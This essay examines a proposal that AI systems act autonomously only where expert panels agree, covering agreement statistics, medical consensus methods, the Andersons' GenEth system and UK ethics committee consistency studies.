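# Letting AI act only where experts agree: moral disagreement as a limit on autonomy

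## The rule and how agreement is measured

Under the proposed agreement rule, an artificial intelligence (AI) system may act on a case without a person's approval only if a named group of experts agrees on the right thing to do. Limits of this kind matter more as AI systems move from answering questions to taking actions, because many actions raise a moral question along with a technical one. For example, software that renews prescriptions will have to handle requests from patients who have skipped their check-ups, and a car that can overrule its driver will sometimes be driven by someone speeding towards a hospital.

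The rule is appealing because people can build the system without first settling what morality requires. They only have to find out where experts already agree. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) proposed a version with ethicists as the experts because they wanted to keep machines out of decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree.

The rule raises two doubts. Experts might disagree so often that it permits almost nothing, and they can agree and still be wrong. Counting verdicts doesn't address the second doubt, because a consensus shows directly what the panel believes and only indirectly what is right. The first doubt is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as agreement.

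### Four choices the rule leaves open

The choice of experts for the panel can determine the outcome before anyone votes. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001), a guide to rating medical procedures, describes a heart panel on which the cardiologists consider angioplasty (widening a blocked artery from the inside) highly appropriate for a certain kind of patient, while the heart surgeons consider it highly inappropriate. A panel drawn from either group alone would agree, but the two panels would reach opposite verdicts. A company that wanted its system to act more often could therefore choose like-minded experts.

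The panel could judge single cases, types of case, or principles. Judging single cases, such as one patient or one research proposal, is accurate but slow, and of little use to a system that has to act before a panel can meet. Fitch and colleagues have panels judge types of case in advance, using lists that range from about 200 types of patient for gallbladder removal to over 3,000 for cataract surgery. Each type has to be uniform enough that one verdict fits everybody in it, and someone or something must then sort each new patient into the right type. Principles, such as "respect a competent patient's refusal", cover the most cases, but people who accept the same principle can still disagree about what it implies in a particular case.

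The rule must also set how much agreement is enough. Requiring unanimity gives every panel member a veto, while requiring only a bare majority lets the system act against the judgement of nearly half the panel.

Last, someone has to decide what happens when agreement falls short. The system then abstains, which means it declines to decide and either does nothing or passes the case to a person. Doing nothing can be risky even when it looks cautious. If a system abstains on a prescription renewal and nobody takes over the case, the patient runs out of medicine.

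### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which judges give the same verdict. It is easy to compute and easy to misread. Take two review boards, the committees that must approve research before it starts, and give both the same 100 research plans, or protocols. Each board approves 90 and rejects 10, and they give the same verdict on 84. The full picture is this:

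| | Board B approves | Board B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board A approves | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Board A rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The boards' 84% agreement is barely higher than chance. If each had rejected ten protocols at random, they would still have agreed on about 82%, because two boards that approve nearly everything will agree on most protocols. Of the ten protocols that Board A rejected, Board B rejected only two.

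Kappa is a measure that takes this into account. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the standard formula, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

κ = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, here 0.84, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. By chance, both boards would approve with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would reject with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so Pe = 0.82. The numerator, 0.02, is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator, 0.18, is the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. κ is therefore about 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

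The result depends heavily on base rates, meaning how common each verdict is. Had the boards each approved 50 protocols instead of 90 and still matched on 84, Pe would have been 0.50 and κ would have been 0.68. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) repeats a common reading of κ, in which values above 0.6 mean high agreement and values below 0.4 mean discord. By that reading, matching on 84% of protocols counts as high agreement when each board approves 50 and as discord when each approves 90.

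Zec and colleagues also found the effect in real data. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by several features. One was whether the trial assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities, and almost every trial assigned them to individuals. Observed agreement on this feature was 0.842, but kappa was only 0.042. The verdicts were more evenly divided on a second feature, whether the trial was of good or poor quality. Observed agreement was only slightly higher, at 0.871, but kappa was 0.735.

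Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa. Zec and colleagues think it is, and recommend the statistician Kilem Gwet's alternative, AC1, which gave 0.881 for the lopsided feature. According to Moons and Vandervieren, Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every rating as random, even though most raters clearly based their ratings on the case. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve by any measure when the cases are nearly all alike.

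Kraemer's side is more convincing for the agreement rule. Somebody deciding whether to trust a panel needs to know if its members can pick out the same problem cases, and two boards that share two rejections out of ten have not shown that they can. Raw agreement is still useful because it measures how often a researcher would have got the same answer from the other board. Studies of agreement ought to report both kappa and raw agreement, along with the base rates. Ranking studies by kappa is unwise, because the make-up of the cases affects the values so much that they are not reliably comparable from one study to another, as Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

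Cohen's formula covers two judges. Fleiss' kappa covers larger panels. It averages the share of pairs of judges who agree on each case, then corrects that average for chance. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but also handles missing ratings and ordered scales, such as marks from 1 to 9.

### From a set of cases to a single case

All these coefficients describe a whole set of cases. The agreement rule needs a score for each case, because it determines whether the system may act on that case.

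Two panels can have the same average agreement even if only one of them is ever unanimous. In a made-up example, two panels of ten experts each judge 100 cases. The first panel splits eight to two on every case, so 29 of the 45 possible pairs of experts agree, or 64%. The second panel is unanimous on 36 cases and splits five to five on the other 64, which gives exactly the same average. If approvals are equally common on both panels, Fleiss' kappa is identical too. But the second panel could let a system act on 36 cases without any expert objecting, while the first panel could not do so on any.

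Case-level agreement is the share of a panel that backs the most common verdict on one case, so an eight-to-two split scores 80%. With only two possible verdicts, the score cannot fall below 50%, so 75% is halfway between an even split and unanimity. The threshold is the case-level agreement that a case must reach before the system may act. Coverage is the share of all cases that reach the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 80% gives the first panel 100% coverage and the second 36%. Raising the threshold to 90% cuts the first panel's coverage to 0% and leaves the second's at 36%.

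Case-level agreement does not correct for chance. If panel members approved nine protocols in ten without reading them, their scores would still average about 90%. Kappa is therefore still useful for checking the panel over a trial set of cases. If kappa is near zero, high scores on single cases may reflect only a shared habit of saying yes.

### How medicine defines consensus

Doctors have needed working definitions of expert agreement for decades because clinical trials do not cover every kind of patient. The two most important traditions both go back to RAND, an American research institute.

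The older one is the Delphi method, which dates from the late 1940s and early 1950s. Experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's results between rounds. Researchers then declare consensus on any item that meets some criterion. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 such studies and found that 81% used a percentage criterion. The usual cut-offs were 70% (87 studies), 80% (67 studies) and 75% (49 studies). The median was 75% and the range was 40% to 100%, so a vote of 76% would count as consensus in some of these studies but not in others.

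"Consensus" can refer to very different levels of agreement. *A Delphi-method-based consensus guideline for definition of treatment-resistant depression for clinical trials* defines 51% to 60% of the votes as a "weak" consensus, 61% to 94% as "moderate", and 95% or more as "strong". An AI developer who promised to act only on "expert consensus" without giving a number would therefore be committing to very little.

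A threshold also means less if someone picks it after seeing the votes. In *Defining consensus*, Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) checked a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus, 72 defined it, and only 64 did so in advance. The most common type of definition was percentage agreement, with a median threshold of 75%, the same as in the later review. The newer studies don't look any better on timing, since Schifano and Niederberger could confirm an advance definition in only 36% of theirs, found 8 studies that set the definition afterwards, and could not tell for the remaining 61%. Much of that may be poor reporting rather than late definitions, but readers can't tell which. Under CREDES, a stricter checklist for Delphi researchers reproduced in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, researchers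 should decide in advance both the criterion and what will happen if the panel does not meet it, and both requirements apply unchanged to AI.

The procedure also affects the count. In one experiment that Schifano and Niederberger describe, experts were more likely to move towards the group's opinion once they learned that more than 75% of the group held it. In another, which kept the cut-off for consensus at 75%, a five-point scale produced the least consensus and a nine-point scale the most, partly because the researchers counted a different number of points as agreement on each scale. Panels that mix professions generally reach consensus on fewer questions than uniform ones. Delphi results still have value, but their percentages describe a panel after some persuasion, and independent judgements of the same cases might well be more divided.

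The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, developed in the 1980s, is closer to what the agreement rule requires. Fitch and colleagues explain that it is meant to detect when experts agree rather than to bring them to agreement. Typically, nine experts receive the same review of the evidence and rate a procedure for each type of patient from 1 (harms greatly outweigh benefits) to 9 (benefits greatly outweigh harms). They rate once at home, then meet to discuss the results, then rate again on their own.

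The classification starts from the median, the middle rating when all nine stand in order. A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure "appropriate", 4 to 6 makes it "uncertain", and 1 to 3 makes it "inappropriate". Disagreement overrides the median. If at least three of the nine experts rate in the 1–3 region and at least three in the 7–9 region, the verdict is "uncertain" wherever the median falls. There is a separate definition of agreement, under which no more than two experts may rate outside the region that contains the median. Many results meet neither definition. Some possible votes show how this works out:

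| Ratings of 1–3 | Ratings of 4–6 | Ratings of 7–9 | Largest share in one region | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 100% | Appropriate, with agreement |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 78% | Appropriate, with agreement |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 67% | Uncertain, because of disagreement |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 56% | Appropriate, with neither agreement nor disagreement |
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 100% | Uncertain, with agreement |

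In the third and fourth rows, a procedure with six supporters out of nine fails and one with five passes. This looks backwards, but the method gives more weight to organised opposition than to scattered doubt. That is reasonable when a doctor uses the rating as advice and still examines the patient, but it seems too lenient for a machine acting alone. If a developer let the machine carry out any procedure rated "appropriate", it could act with the support of only five of the nine panellists. The stricter definition of agreement requires seven of nine, or 78%, which is close to the usual Delphi cut-off.

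In the last row, all nine experts agree on a rating of 5, which can mean either that the benefits and harms are about equal or that the expert cannot judge. A system could presumably make either choice if the panel agrees that both are acceptable, but it should abstain if the panel agrees that nobody can tell. A panel advising an AI system would therefore need to record these two judgments separately.

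Fixed cut-offs also produce odd results when ratings fall close to them. Fitch and colleagues give the example of twelve experts, six of whom rate a procedure from 1 to 3 and six from 6 to 8. By the usual definition this is not disagreement, because only two of the high ratings reach 7. Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid devised an alternative based on the spread of the middle ratings, which allows more spread when the ratings lean towards one end of the scale. By this measure the twelve experts disagree. When the researchers tried it on 5,566 types of patient, it gave a different result from the usual definition in only 96. On this evidence, the choice between reasonable formulas matters much less than the choice of panel or threshold.

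### Values, facts and noise

A 60% agreement score doesn't show why the other 40% disagreed. Suppose two doctors must decide which of two patients gets the only available kidney, and they choose differently. They may have different values, with one giving priority to the younger patient and the other to the patient who has waited longer. They may share the same values but disagree about the facts, such as how many years of life each patient would gain. Or the difference may be noise, meaning one of them would have chosen differently on another day.

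Disagreements about facts should shrink as evidence improves, and there are signs that they do. Fitch and colleagues cite an American study in which three randomly selected panels rated hysterectomy and three rated operations to restore blood flow to the heart. The panels agreed less on hysterectomy, for which the evidence was much weaker. The effect of evidence on agreement is one reason every member of a RAND/UCLA panel gets the same literature review. The meeting between rounds is meant to separate "real" disagreement from "artifactual" disagreement caused by tiredness or misunderstanding. Sometimes the experts have pictured different patients from the same description, and splitting the description in two resolves the disagreement.

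Measuring noise requires asking the same person the same question more than once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) put the same questions about who should receive a kidney to the same participants in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order, and counted how often people gave a different answer. Some of the scenarios were controversial and some were not. A changed answer is not always noise in the strict sense, since the person may have reconsidered, but it cannot come from a difference between people. Most studies of moral opinion cannot detect such changes because they ask each participant only once.

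Even modest noise greatly lowers agreement scores. Two people who hold exactly the same view, but who each independently answer against it one time in ten, will give different verdicts 18% of the time. The two boards above split on 16% of their protocols. Based on that figure alone, both boards might have thought all 100 protocols acceptable and each rejected ten by mistake.

More research can settle a dispute about facts, and a second vote or a larger panel can average out noise. Neither does much to resolve a conflict of values, which is presumably what Anderson and Anderson had in mind when they limited their version of the rule to "genuine" disagreement. A system that only checks whether the level of agreement meets a threshold will abstain in all three cases. Abstaining is often right, because uncertain facts are also a reason for caution, but it is wasteful when the panel would have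 agreed after reading the same evidence and voting again a week later.

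## The consensus-of-ethicists proposal and the GenEth system

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have defended different versions of the agreement rule. Anderson and Anderson (2009), in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, wanted to limit machines' contact with humans to activities where moral consensus exists, even if people had to give up some uses they would like. In the 2014 paper on GenEth, a program that learns ethical principles from ethicists' verdicts, they ruled out machine decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, ruled out decisions on which there is "no consensus at present". The 2015 version is stricter because it also covers questions that ethicists have not yet considered.

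The strictest version appears in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a reply by eight researchers, including the Andersons, to an attack on their field. The Andersons write that a machine should not operate autonomously in a domain if there is no consensus on how it should behave in situations it might face there. Taken literally, this rule would forbid a car from ever overruling its driver because of one contested dilemma, even when everyone thinks it should. They may not mean it so literally, since few domains would meet that standard.

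Every version of the proposal is of little use unless ethicists agree fairly often, and the Andersons expect that they will. In 2009 they argued that people dwell on unresolved issues, such as abortion, and overlook what ethicists have settled, such as the wrongness of slavery. Ten years later they added that many ethical dilemmas are not matters of life and death. For example, the robot they were developing for elderly people has to weigh offering to help against keeping its own battery charged.

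Their most distinctive argument is that people will agree more easily about how machines should behave towards humans than about how humans should behave towards each other. The reason seems to be one given in the 2019 paper, that people thinking about how machines should treat them are not trying to protect their own position in life. They therefore reason a little as if behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", choosing rules for a society without knowing what place they will have in it. This is plausible for a robot that looks after one patient, but less so for a car, because drivers and pedestrians may want different things from software that can overrule the driver.

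Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020) partly support the Andersons in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field. They think that experts and the public largely agree on adequate moral behaviour in many everyday domains, although experts are sometimes deeply divided on fundamental issues. But the Andersons' prediction is hard to test if developers also follow their rule, because they would then use machines only where ethicists agree, and the prediction would automatically come true. The important claim, that ethicists will agree where companies want to use machines, needs evidence.

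### MedEthEx

The Andersons start from the work of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm. Each is binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a particular case. The Andersons wanted a rule instead, so they planned to collect cases on which ethicists agree, use machine learning to find a principle that fits all the verdicts, and apply that principle to new cases.

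Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, tried this with MedEthEx, a program that gives advice on a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The researchers scored both options on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. This gave 18 possible cases, and they told the program the right answer to four:

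- A patient's long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication, and without an antibiotic he will probably die. The doctor should accept his refusal.
- A patient has heard false rumours about a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus. The doctor should accept this refusal too, because so little is at stake.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer. The doctor should try again.
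- A depressed patient refuses simple surgery that could vastly improve his life. The doctor should try again.

MedEthEx learned from these cases that a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Anderson and Anderson report that this principle gives the correct answer in the other 14 cases.

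"Correct" meant in line with a 1989 book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and with the views of the project's own ethicist, which the researchers took to reflect a general consensus. They don't report polling anyone else. They may have been right that a consensus existed, but they assumed it, and the agreement rule requires somebody to check.

MedEthEx only advised people, so it could easily abstain. Anderson and colleagues saw the ability to pass difficult decisions to the human user as an advantage of advisory systems. Abstaining was harder for their next system, EthEl, which reminds patients to take their medication and decides when a refusal is serious enough to notify a supervisor.

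### How GenEth learns a principle

GenEth is a general tool that doesn't assume any particular list of duties. An ethicist describes a type of dilemma with two possible actions, enters example cases, names the ethically relevant features of each and says which action is preferable.

The program scores each feature of an action as an integer, positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent. Each feature has a duty either to maximise it, as with respect for autonomy, or to minimise it, as with harm. An action is represented as a row of numbers showing how far it satisfies or violates each duty. A case is the preferable action's row minus the other action's row. Reversing the subtraction gives a negative case, a verdict the principle must not produce.

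Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a car that can take over from its driver. In Case 1, an object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The car should leave the driver in control. In Case 2, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over.

| | Preventing a collision | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
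| Case 1: take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Case 1: leave the driver in control (preferable) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Case 1: difference** | **0** | **0** | **2** |
| Case 2: take control (preferable) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Case 2: leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Case 2: difference** | **0** | **2** | **−2** |

A principle has one or more clauses, each setting minimum values for the differences between two actions. The first action is preferable to the second if the differences meet every minimum in at least one clause. GenEth starts with minimums so low that every comparison passes, then raises them and adds clauses until all the positive cases pass and none of the negative ones do. This is a form of inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that infers logical rules from positive and negative examples.

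For Case 1 the differences can run from −2 to 2, so GenEth starts with a minimum of −2 for each duty. Both the positive case (0, 0, 2) and the negative case (0, 0, −2) pass. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 excludes the negative case, which gives the principle

Δautonomy ≥ −1

where Δ is the difference between the two actions.

Case 2 breaks this principle, because taking control is now right even though it costs two points of autonomy. GenEth also has a new negative case to exclude, (0, −2, 2). Setting the minimums for both lane-keeping and autonomy at −1 excludes both negative cases, but it excludes the positive Case 2 as well. GenEth therefore adds another clause to let that case in:

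(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

For a car choosing between these two actions, this means roughly that it should take over if that would keep it in its lane better, and otherwise leave the driver alone.

Four more cases add speeding and harm to people. In one, the driver is speeding to a hospital, and in another, the driver is about to hit a pedestrian and has not braked. The final principle has five clauses, which the Andersons summarise as staying in lane, avoiding collisions and harm to people, and preventing speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

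The principle fits all six verdicts, but people who agree on six cases have not necessarily agreed on everything the principle implies. In an invented variant of Case 1, the driver pulls out to avoid an obstacle, and the car could take control, steer back into the lane and hit the obstacle. Taking control scores (−1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−2, 2, −2). Under the two-case principle, the car should steer into the obstacle because that improves lane-keeping by two points. The six-case principle keeps the lane-keeping clause but also has one favouring whichever action better prevents a collision. Each action therefore counts as preferable to the other, which GenEth treats as a tie.

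An ethicist could correct this by entering the new case, and the Andersons acknowledge that six cases cannot cover every situation a driving system will face. But no ethicist endorsed the tie. A machine allowed to act on any verdict that follows from a principle learned this way will sometimes act where experts have not agreed.

### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons devised an Ethical Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, to compare GenEth's principles with ethicists' judgement. The machine and an ethicist answer the same questions. The machine passes if "a significant number" of the answers match, though the Andersons did not specify that number.

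The Andersons gave 28 multiple-choice dilemmas to five ethicists, including the project's own. The dilemmas came from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, responding to refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched GenEth's. The project's ethicist matched it on all 28 dilemmas, and the other four on 25, 25, 24 and 21. The Andersons called this result promising. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) describes the test as one of the existing approaches to validating ethical machines.

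For the agreement rule, it matters more how often the ethicists agreed with one another. All five gave the same answer on 17 dilemmas. The other 11 drew 17 dissenting answers between them, never more than two on the same dilemma, so five dilemmas must have split four to one and six must have split three to two. Coverage then depends on the threshold:

| Agreement required | Dilemmas that qualify | Coverage |
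|---|---|---|
| All five ethicists | 17 of 28 | 61% |
| At least four of five | 22 of 28 | 79% |
| At least three of five | 28 of 28 | 100% |

Anderson and Anderson in effect choose the bottom row, since they write that majority agreement on all 28 dilemmas shows a consensus. But five people choosing between two actions always produce a majority. The test found that the majority always sided with GenEth, which supports the program but is little evidence of consensus. Under the usual 75% cut-off in Delphi studies, four of the five would have to agree, and the machine would have to abstain on six dilemmas.

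Six of the majorities depend on the project's own ethicist. Without that person's answers, those six dilemmas become two-two ties, and the other four ethicists have a majority on only 22 of the 28. Their answers match the system's 85% of the time, compared with 88% when the project's ethicist is included. The number of unanimous dilemmas stays at 17, so requiring unanimity is the threshold least affected by that person's answers.

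Across the whole test, two ethicists picked at random would have agreed on 80% of the dilemmas. Kappa was therefore at most about 0.6, on the border of what many researchers call high agreement. This level of agreement is respectable, but the panel was very small.

About 60% of the test questions were cases from which GenEth had learned its principles. GenEth fits its training cases by design, so on those questions the test measures only whether other ethicists share the verdicts its teachers gave. That is useful for the agreement rule, but it doesn't measure how well the program handles new cases. The training cases were also supposed to be ones on which ethicists agree, which probably raised the level of agreement. On the other hand, the whole test consisted of dilemmas, while many of a machine's decisions may raise no difficult moral question. For both reasons, 61% is not an estimate of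 coverage in real use.

The ethicists disagreed most about refusal of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built to handle. The researchers had chosen medical ethics in 2006 partly because they thought experts agreed more there than in other areas of applied ethics. In 2014 they replied that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive domain, and that the ethicists agreed more clearly in the other three domains.

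Comparing medication reminders with refusals of treatment gives their argument about machines some support. Both raise nearly the same conflict, since a patient declines something that would help. The ethicists agreed more about the reminder dilemmas, in which a machine must respond. But the stakes and the available actions differ as well. A better test would give a panel identical dilemmas and change only whether a human or a machine has to act. Anderson and Anderson repeat the argument about how machines should treat us in the longer version of the GenEth paper, published in the robotics journal *Paladyn* in 2018.

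### Objections to the method

In GenEth, the ethicist who supplies the verdicts also supplies the features. Anything the ethicist leaves out can neither affect the principle nor show up as a disagreement. MedEthEx had the same limitation. Its creators took its duties from a standard list of four in medical ethics but left out justice, and said they did not yet know how far bioethicists would agree once justice was involved. A panel might agree that a doctor should try again to persuade a patient to accept treatment, then disagree on learning that the treatment would take up a scarce hospital bed.

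Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to relying on ethicists' intuitions at all. They argue that morally irrelevant details can sway intuitions, and that professionals' intuitions do not differ significantly from other people's. Their evidence on professionals is indirect because the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour, as they say in a footnote. The worry still matters for the agreement rule, since a panel's members may agree only because they share a bias.

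A proposed alternative would replace intuition with principles in the tradition of Immanuel Kant. One principle requires that a person's reasons for an action must still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Stealing a watch because nobody is guarding it fails this test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did so. Using such principles would remove the need for a panel to vote on cases, but ethicists also disagree about whether Kantian theory is correct.

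Hooker and Kim also criticise GenEth's approach to autonomy, but less successfully. In their example, a company could please 10,000 stockholders by sending one innocent manager to prison. They argue that the Andersons would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefits. But the program compares the score for each duty with a minimum instead of adding the scores up. In MedEthEx, accepting a fully autonomous refusal is preferable no matter how much harm follows or benefit is lost. A similar clause could protect the manager, however many stockholders there were.

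Their strongest objection is that a machine may face situations in which it has to choose, and "not making a choice is itself a choice". The Andersons' own examples show this. If a car abstains because ethicists disagree about whether it should take control, the driver stays in control, which is one of the two disputed actions. EthEl might abstain by referring the case to a supervisor, but the dispute is about whether to notify the supervisor. Abstention is neutral only if the machine can hand over the decision without carrying out one of the options. MedEthEx could do that because it only gave advice. For a machine that acts, somebody has to choose the default, and the agreement rule doesn't specify how.

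The problem also arises outside emergencies. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how GenEth later chose actions for a simulated small humanoid robot, the Nao. The robot had six options, including charging itself, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer. A robot like this is always doing something, even if only standing still.

Some researchers try to plan for disagreement instead of avoiding it. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) presents a method for planning a machine's actions using several moral theories that may conflict. Stakeholders can rank the theories by importance. The machine can then act without a consensus, but somebody must first decide which theories to include and how to rank them.

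In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the critique that the eight researchers were answering, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) doubt that right answers are available even for everyday dilemmas. Suppose an elderly person asks a robot to fetch a fourth glass of wine. In Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons reply that the doctor's instructions would be an important factor, and that if the doctor has asked the robot to get in touch, it should do that instead of fetching the wine. Their co-author Erica Neely thinks a care robot should probably refuse, while a robot that merely serves as an extra pair of hands should fetch the wine, though the answer might change for a patient who is dying. These answers differ partly because the question leaves out details such as the robot's purpose and the patient's condition. Given those details, the researchers might well agree.

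The Andersons' own reply about disagreement is similar. They say GenEth can show whether ethicists disagree about which features are relevant, how strongly each is present, or how much weight each deserves. That would be valuable because ethicists who score the features differently may be disputing facts, while those who give identical scores but reach opposite verdicts probably have conflicting values.

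GenEth is less good at distinguishing a missing feature from a conflict of values. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, it detects a contradiction, and the ethicist must find another relevant feature or use a finer scale. This makes sense if both verdicts are correct. But if they come from two people with different values, the ethicist could keep adding features until the contradiction disappeared, which would hide the conflict inside the principle.

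The dilemmas that split the panel in the Ethical Turing Test were a good opportunity to try this kind of diagnosis. Anderson and Anderson instead suggested that rewording the questions to reflect the ethical features more pointedly would improve the result. That might increase agreement, but partly by telling the ethicists which features to consider.

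## UK research ethics committees given the same application

The ethicists in the Ethical Turing Test chose between two actions in short written dilemmas. Research ethics committees, the UK's review boards, judge real research plans and decide whether the research can start. Researchers have several times given the same plan to more than one committee, so their answers can be compared.

### What a committee decides

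Research ethics committees are made up of volunteers, some with a professional background in medicine or research and some without. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes English committees of up to 18 members, which met once a month and considered about six studies in four hours. Members ask whether a study's likely benefits outweigh its risks, and how the researchers will obtain consent and protect participants.

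When the studies below were done, a committee could give a favourable opinion, which let the research go ahead, or an unfavourable one. It could also give a provisional opinion, which meant it wanted changes or more information before deciding. The *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), in force since April 2026, replaces the provisional opinion with a "favourable opinion subject to conditions". This works in much the same way, since the applicant must still supply what the committee has asked for before it confirms its opinion. But the new name could make committees look more consistent than they used to, if future studies count conditional approvals as approvals.

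Normally only one committee reviews each application. A central process assigns it, and in general any committee in the UK may review it. Many older comparisons came from studies at several sites, whose researchers had to apply to more than one committee. Now that one opinion covers the whole country, several committees usually review the same application only when somebody wants to compare them.

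In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members on what makes a good research ethics review* (2023), committee members said they formed their opinions by discussing proposals together and commonly reached consensus. A comparison of committees therefore treats each one as a single judge and doesn't count any dissent within it.

### Eighteen applications, three committees each

*Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making* (Angell, Sutton and colleagues, 2006) compared the three committees in one English health region over a year. Angell, who worked as the committees' administrator, picked 18 applications to cover different types of study and both new and experienced applicants. One committee took the lead on each application and sent the applicant its decision. The other two received the same application as an unlabelled "dummy" among their ordinary work, though members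 may sometimes have guessed which applications were dummies.

| Decisions of the three committees | Applications |
|---|---|
| All provisional | 10 |
| All unfavourable | 1 |
| Two provisional, one unfavourable | 3 |
| Two unfavourable, one provisional | 1 |
| Two provisional, one favourable | 1 |
| Two provisional, one "outside remit" | 1 |
| One provisional, one unfavourable, one "outside remit" | 1 |

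The committees were unanimous on 11 of the 18 applications, or 61%. The five ethicists who tested GenEth were unanimous equally often, but unanimity should be easier for three committees than for five ethicists.

Ten of the 11 unanimous decisions were provisional, meaning the committees agreed that they were not ready to decide. All three gave the same final answer on only one application, which they refused. An AI system that could act only on the committees' unanimous decisions would have asked for more information on ten applications, refused one and approved none.

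The disagreements were also milder than "7 out of 18" suggests. No application got a favourable opinion from one committee and an unfavourable opinion from another. Five got both provisional and unfavourable opinions, and a provisional opinion can still lead to approval or refusal.

To calculate kappa, Angell and colleagues counted the single favourable decision as provisional. On that basis, two committees picked at random gave the same decision 76% of the time. But about 80% of decisions were provisional, so chance alone would have produced agreement 66% of the time, and kappa was only 0.286.

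The 95% confidence interval for kappa ran from −0.06, which is slightly less agreement than expected by chance, to 0.73, which many researchers would call high. The study therefore can't show whether agreement was weak or strong, although it is good evidence that agreement wasn't close to perfect. Angell and colleagues say only that agreement was probably better than chance and might be called "slight". The rate of unanimity is nearly as uncertain. If the 18 applications had been a random sample, the true rate could have been anything from about 39% to 80%. Halving the width of these intervals would take roughly four times as many applications, or more than 200 committee reviews. Committees do this work unpaid, which is probably one reason larger studies are rare.

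### Agreement on verdicts and agreement on reasons

Three committees can all give an application a provisional decision and still ask for different changes. A follow-up study, *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007), compared the 54 letters the committees wrote about the same 18 applications. The most common concern was informed consent, followed by research design. But committees reviewing the same application could identify different problems and recommend different remedies.

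Edwards, Stone and Swift (2007), in *Differences between research ethics committees*, found the same pattern in a review of 26 earlier articles from Europe and the United States that compared committees' judgements. Only five articles reported that some committees had approved a protocol that others rejected, but all 26 reported differences in the changes that committees demanded, on matters such as consent, recruitment, risks and compensation.

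Five out of 26 is not an estimate of how often committees conflict. Most of the articles were anecdotal reports by researchers who had been trying to start a study, and a researcher whose committees all gave the same answer had little reason to write one. If anything, this should have made outright conflict look more common than it was.

The most detailed evidence on committees' reasons comes from the Shared Ethical Debate exercises. In each exercise, the Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees the English committees, sends around twenty committees a real application that has already received a final opinion. Trace and Kolstoe analysed the minutes from two exercises. Exercise 19 used a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections, and exercise 20 used a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborn babies who share a bed with a parent.

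| | Exercise 19: herbal medicine | Exercise 20: sleep boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Committees | 15 | 20 |
| Provisional opinions | 9 | 15 |
| Unfavourable opinions | 6 | 5 |
| Case-level agreement | 60% | 75% |
| Chance that two random committees gave the same opinion | 49% | 61% |
| Themes raised by any committee | 130 | 87 |
| Themes raised by more than half the committees | 8 | 10 |

Two committees picked at random were slightly more likely to disagree about the herbal medicine trial than to agree. Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why some committees refused it outright while others with similar concerns asked for changes.

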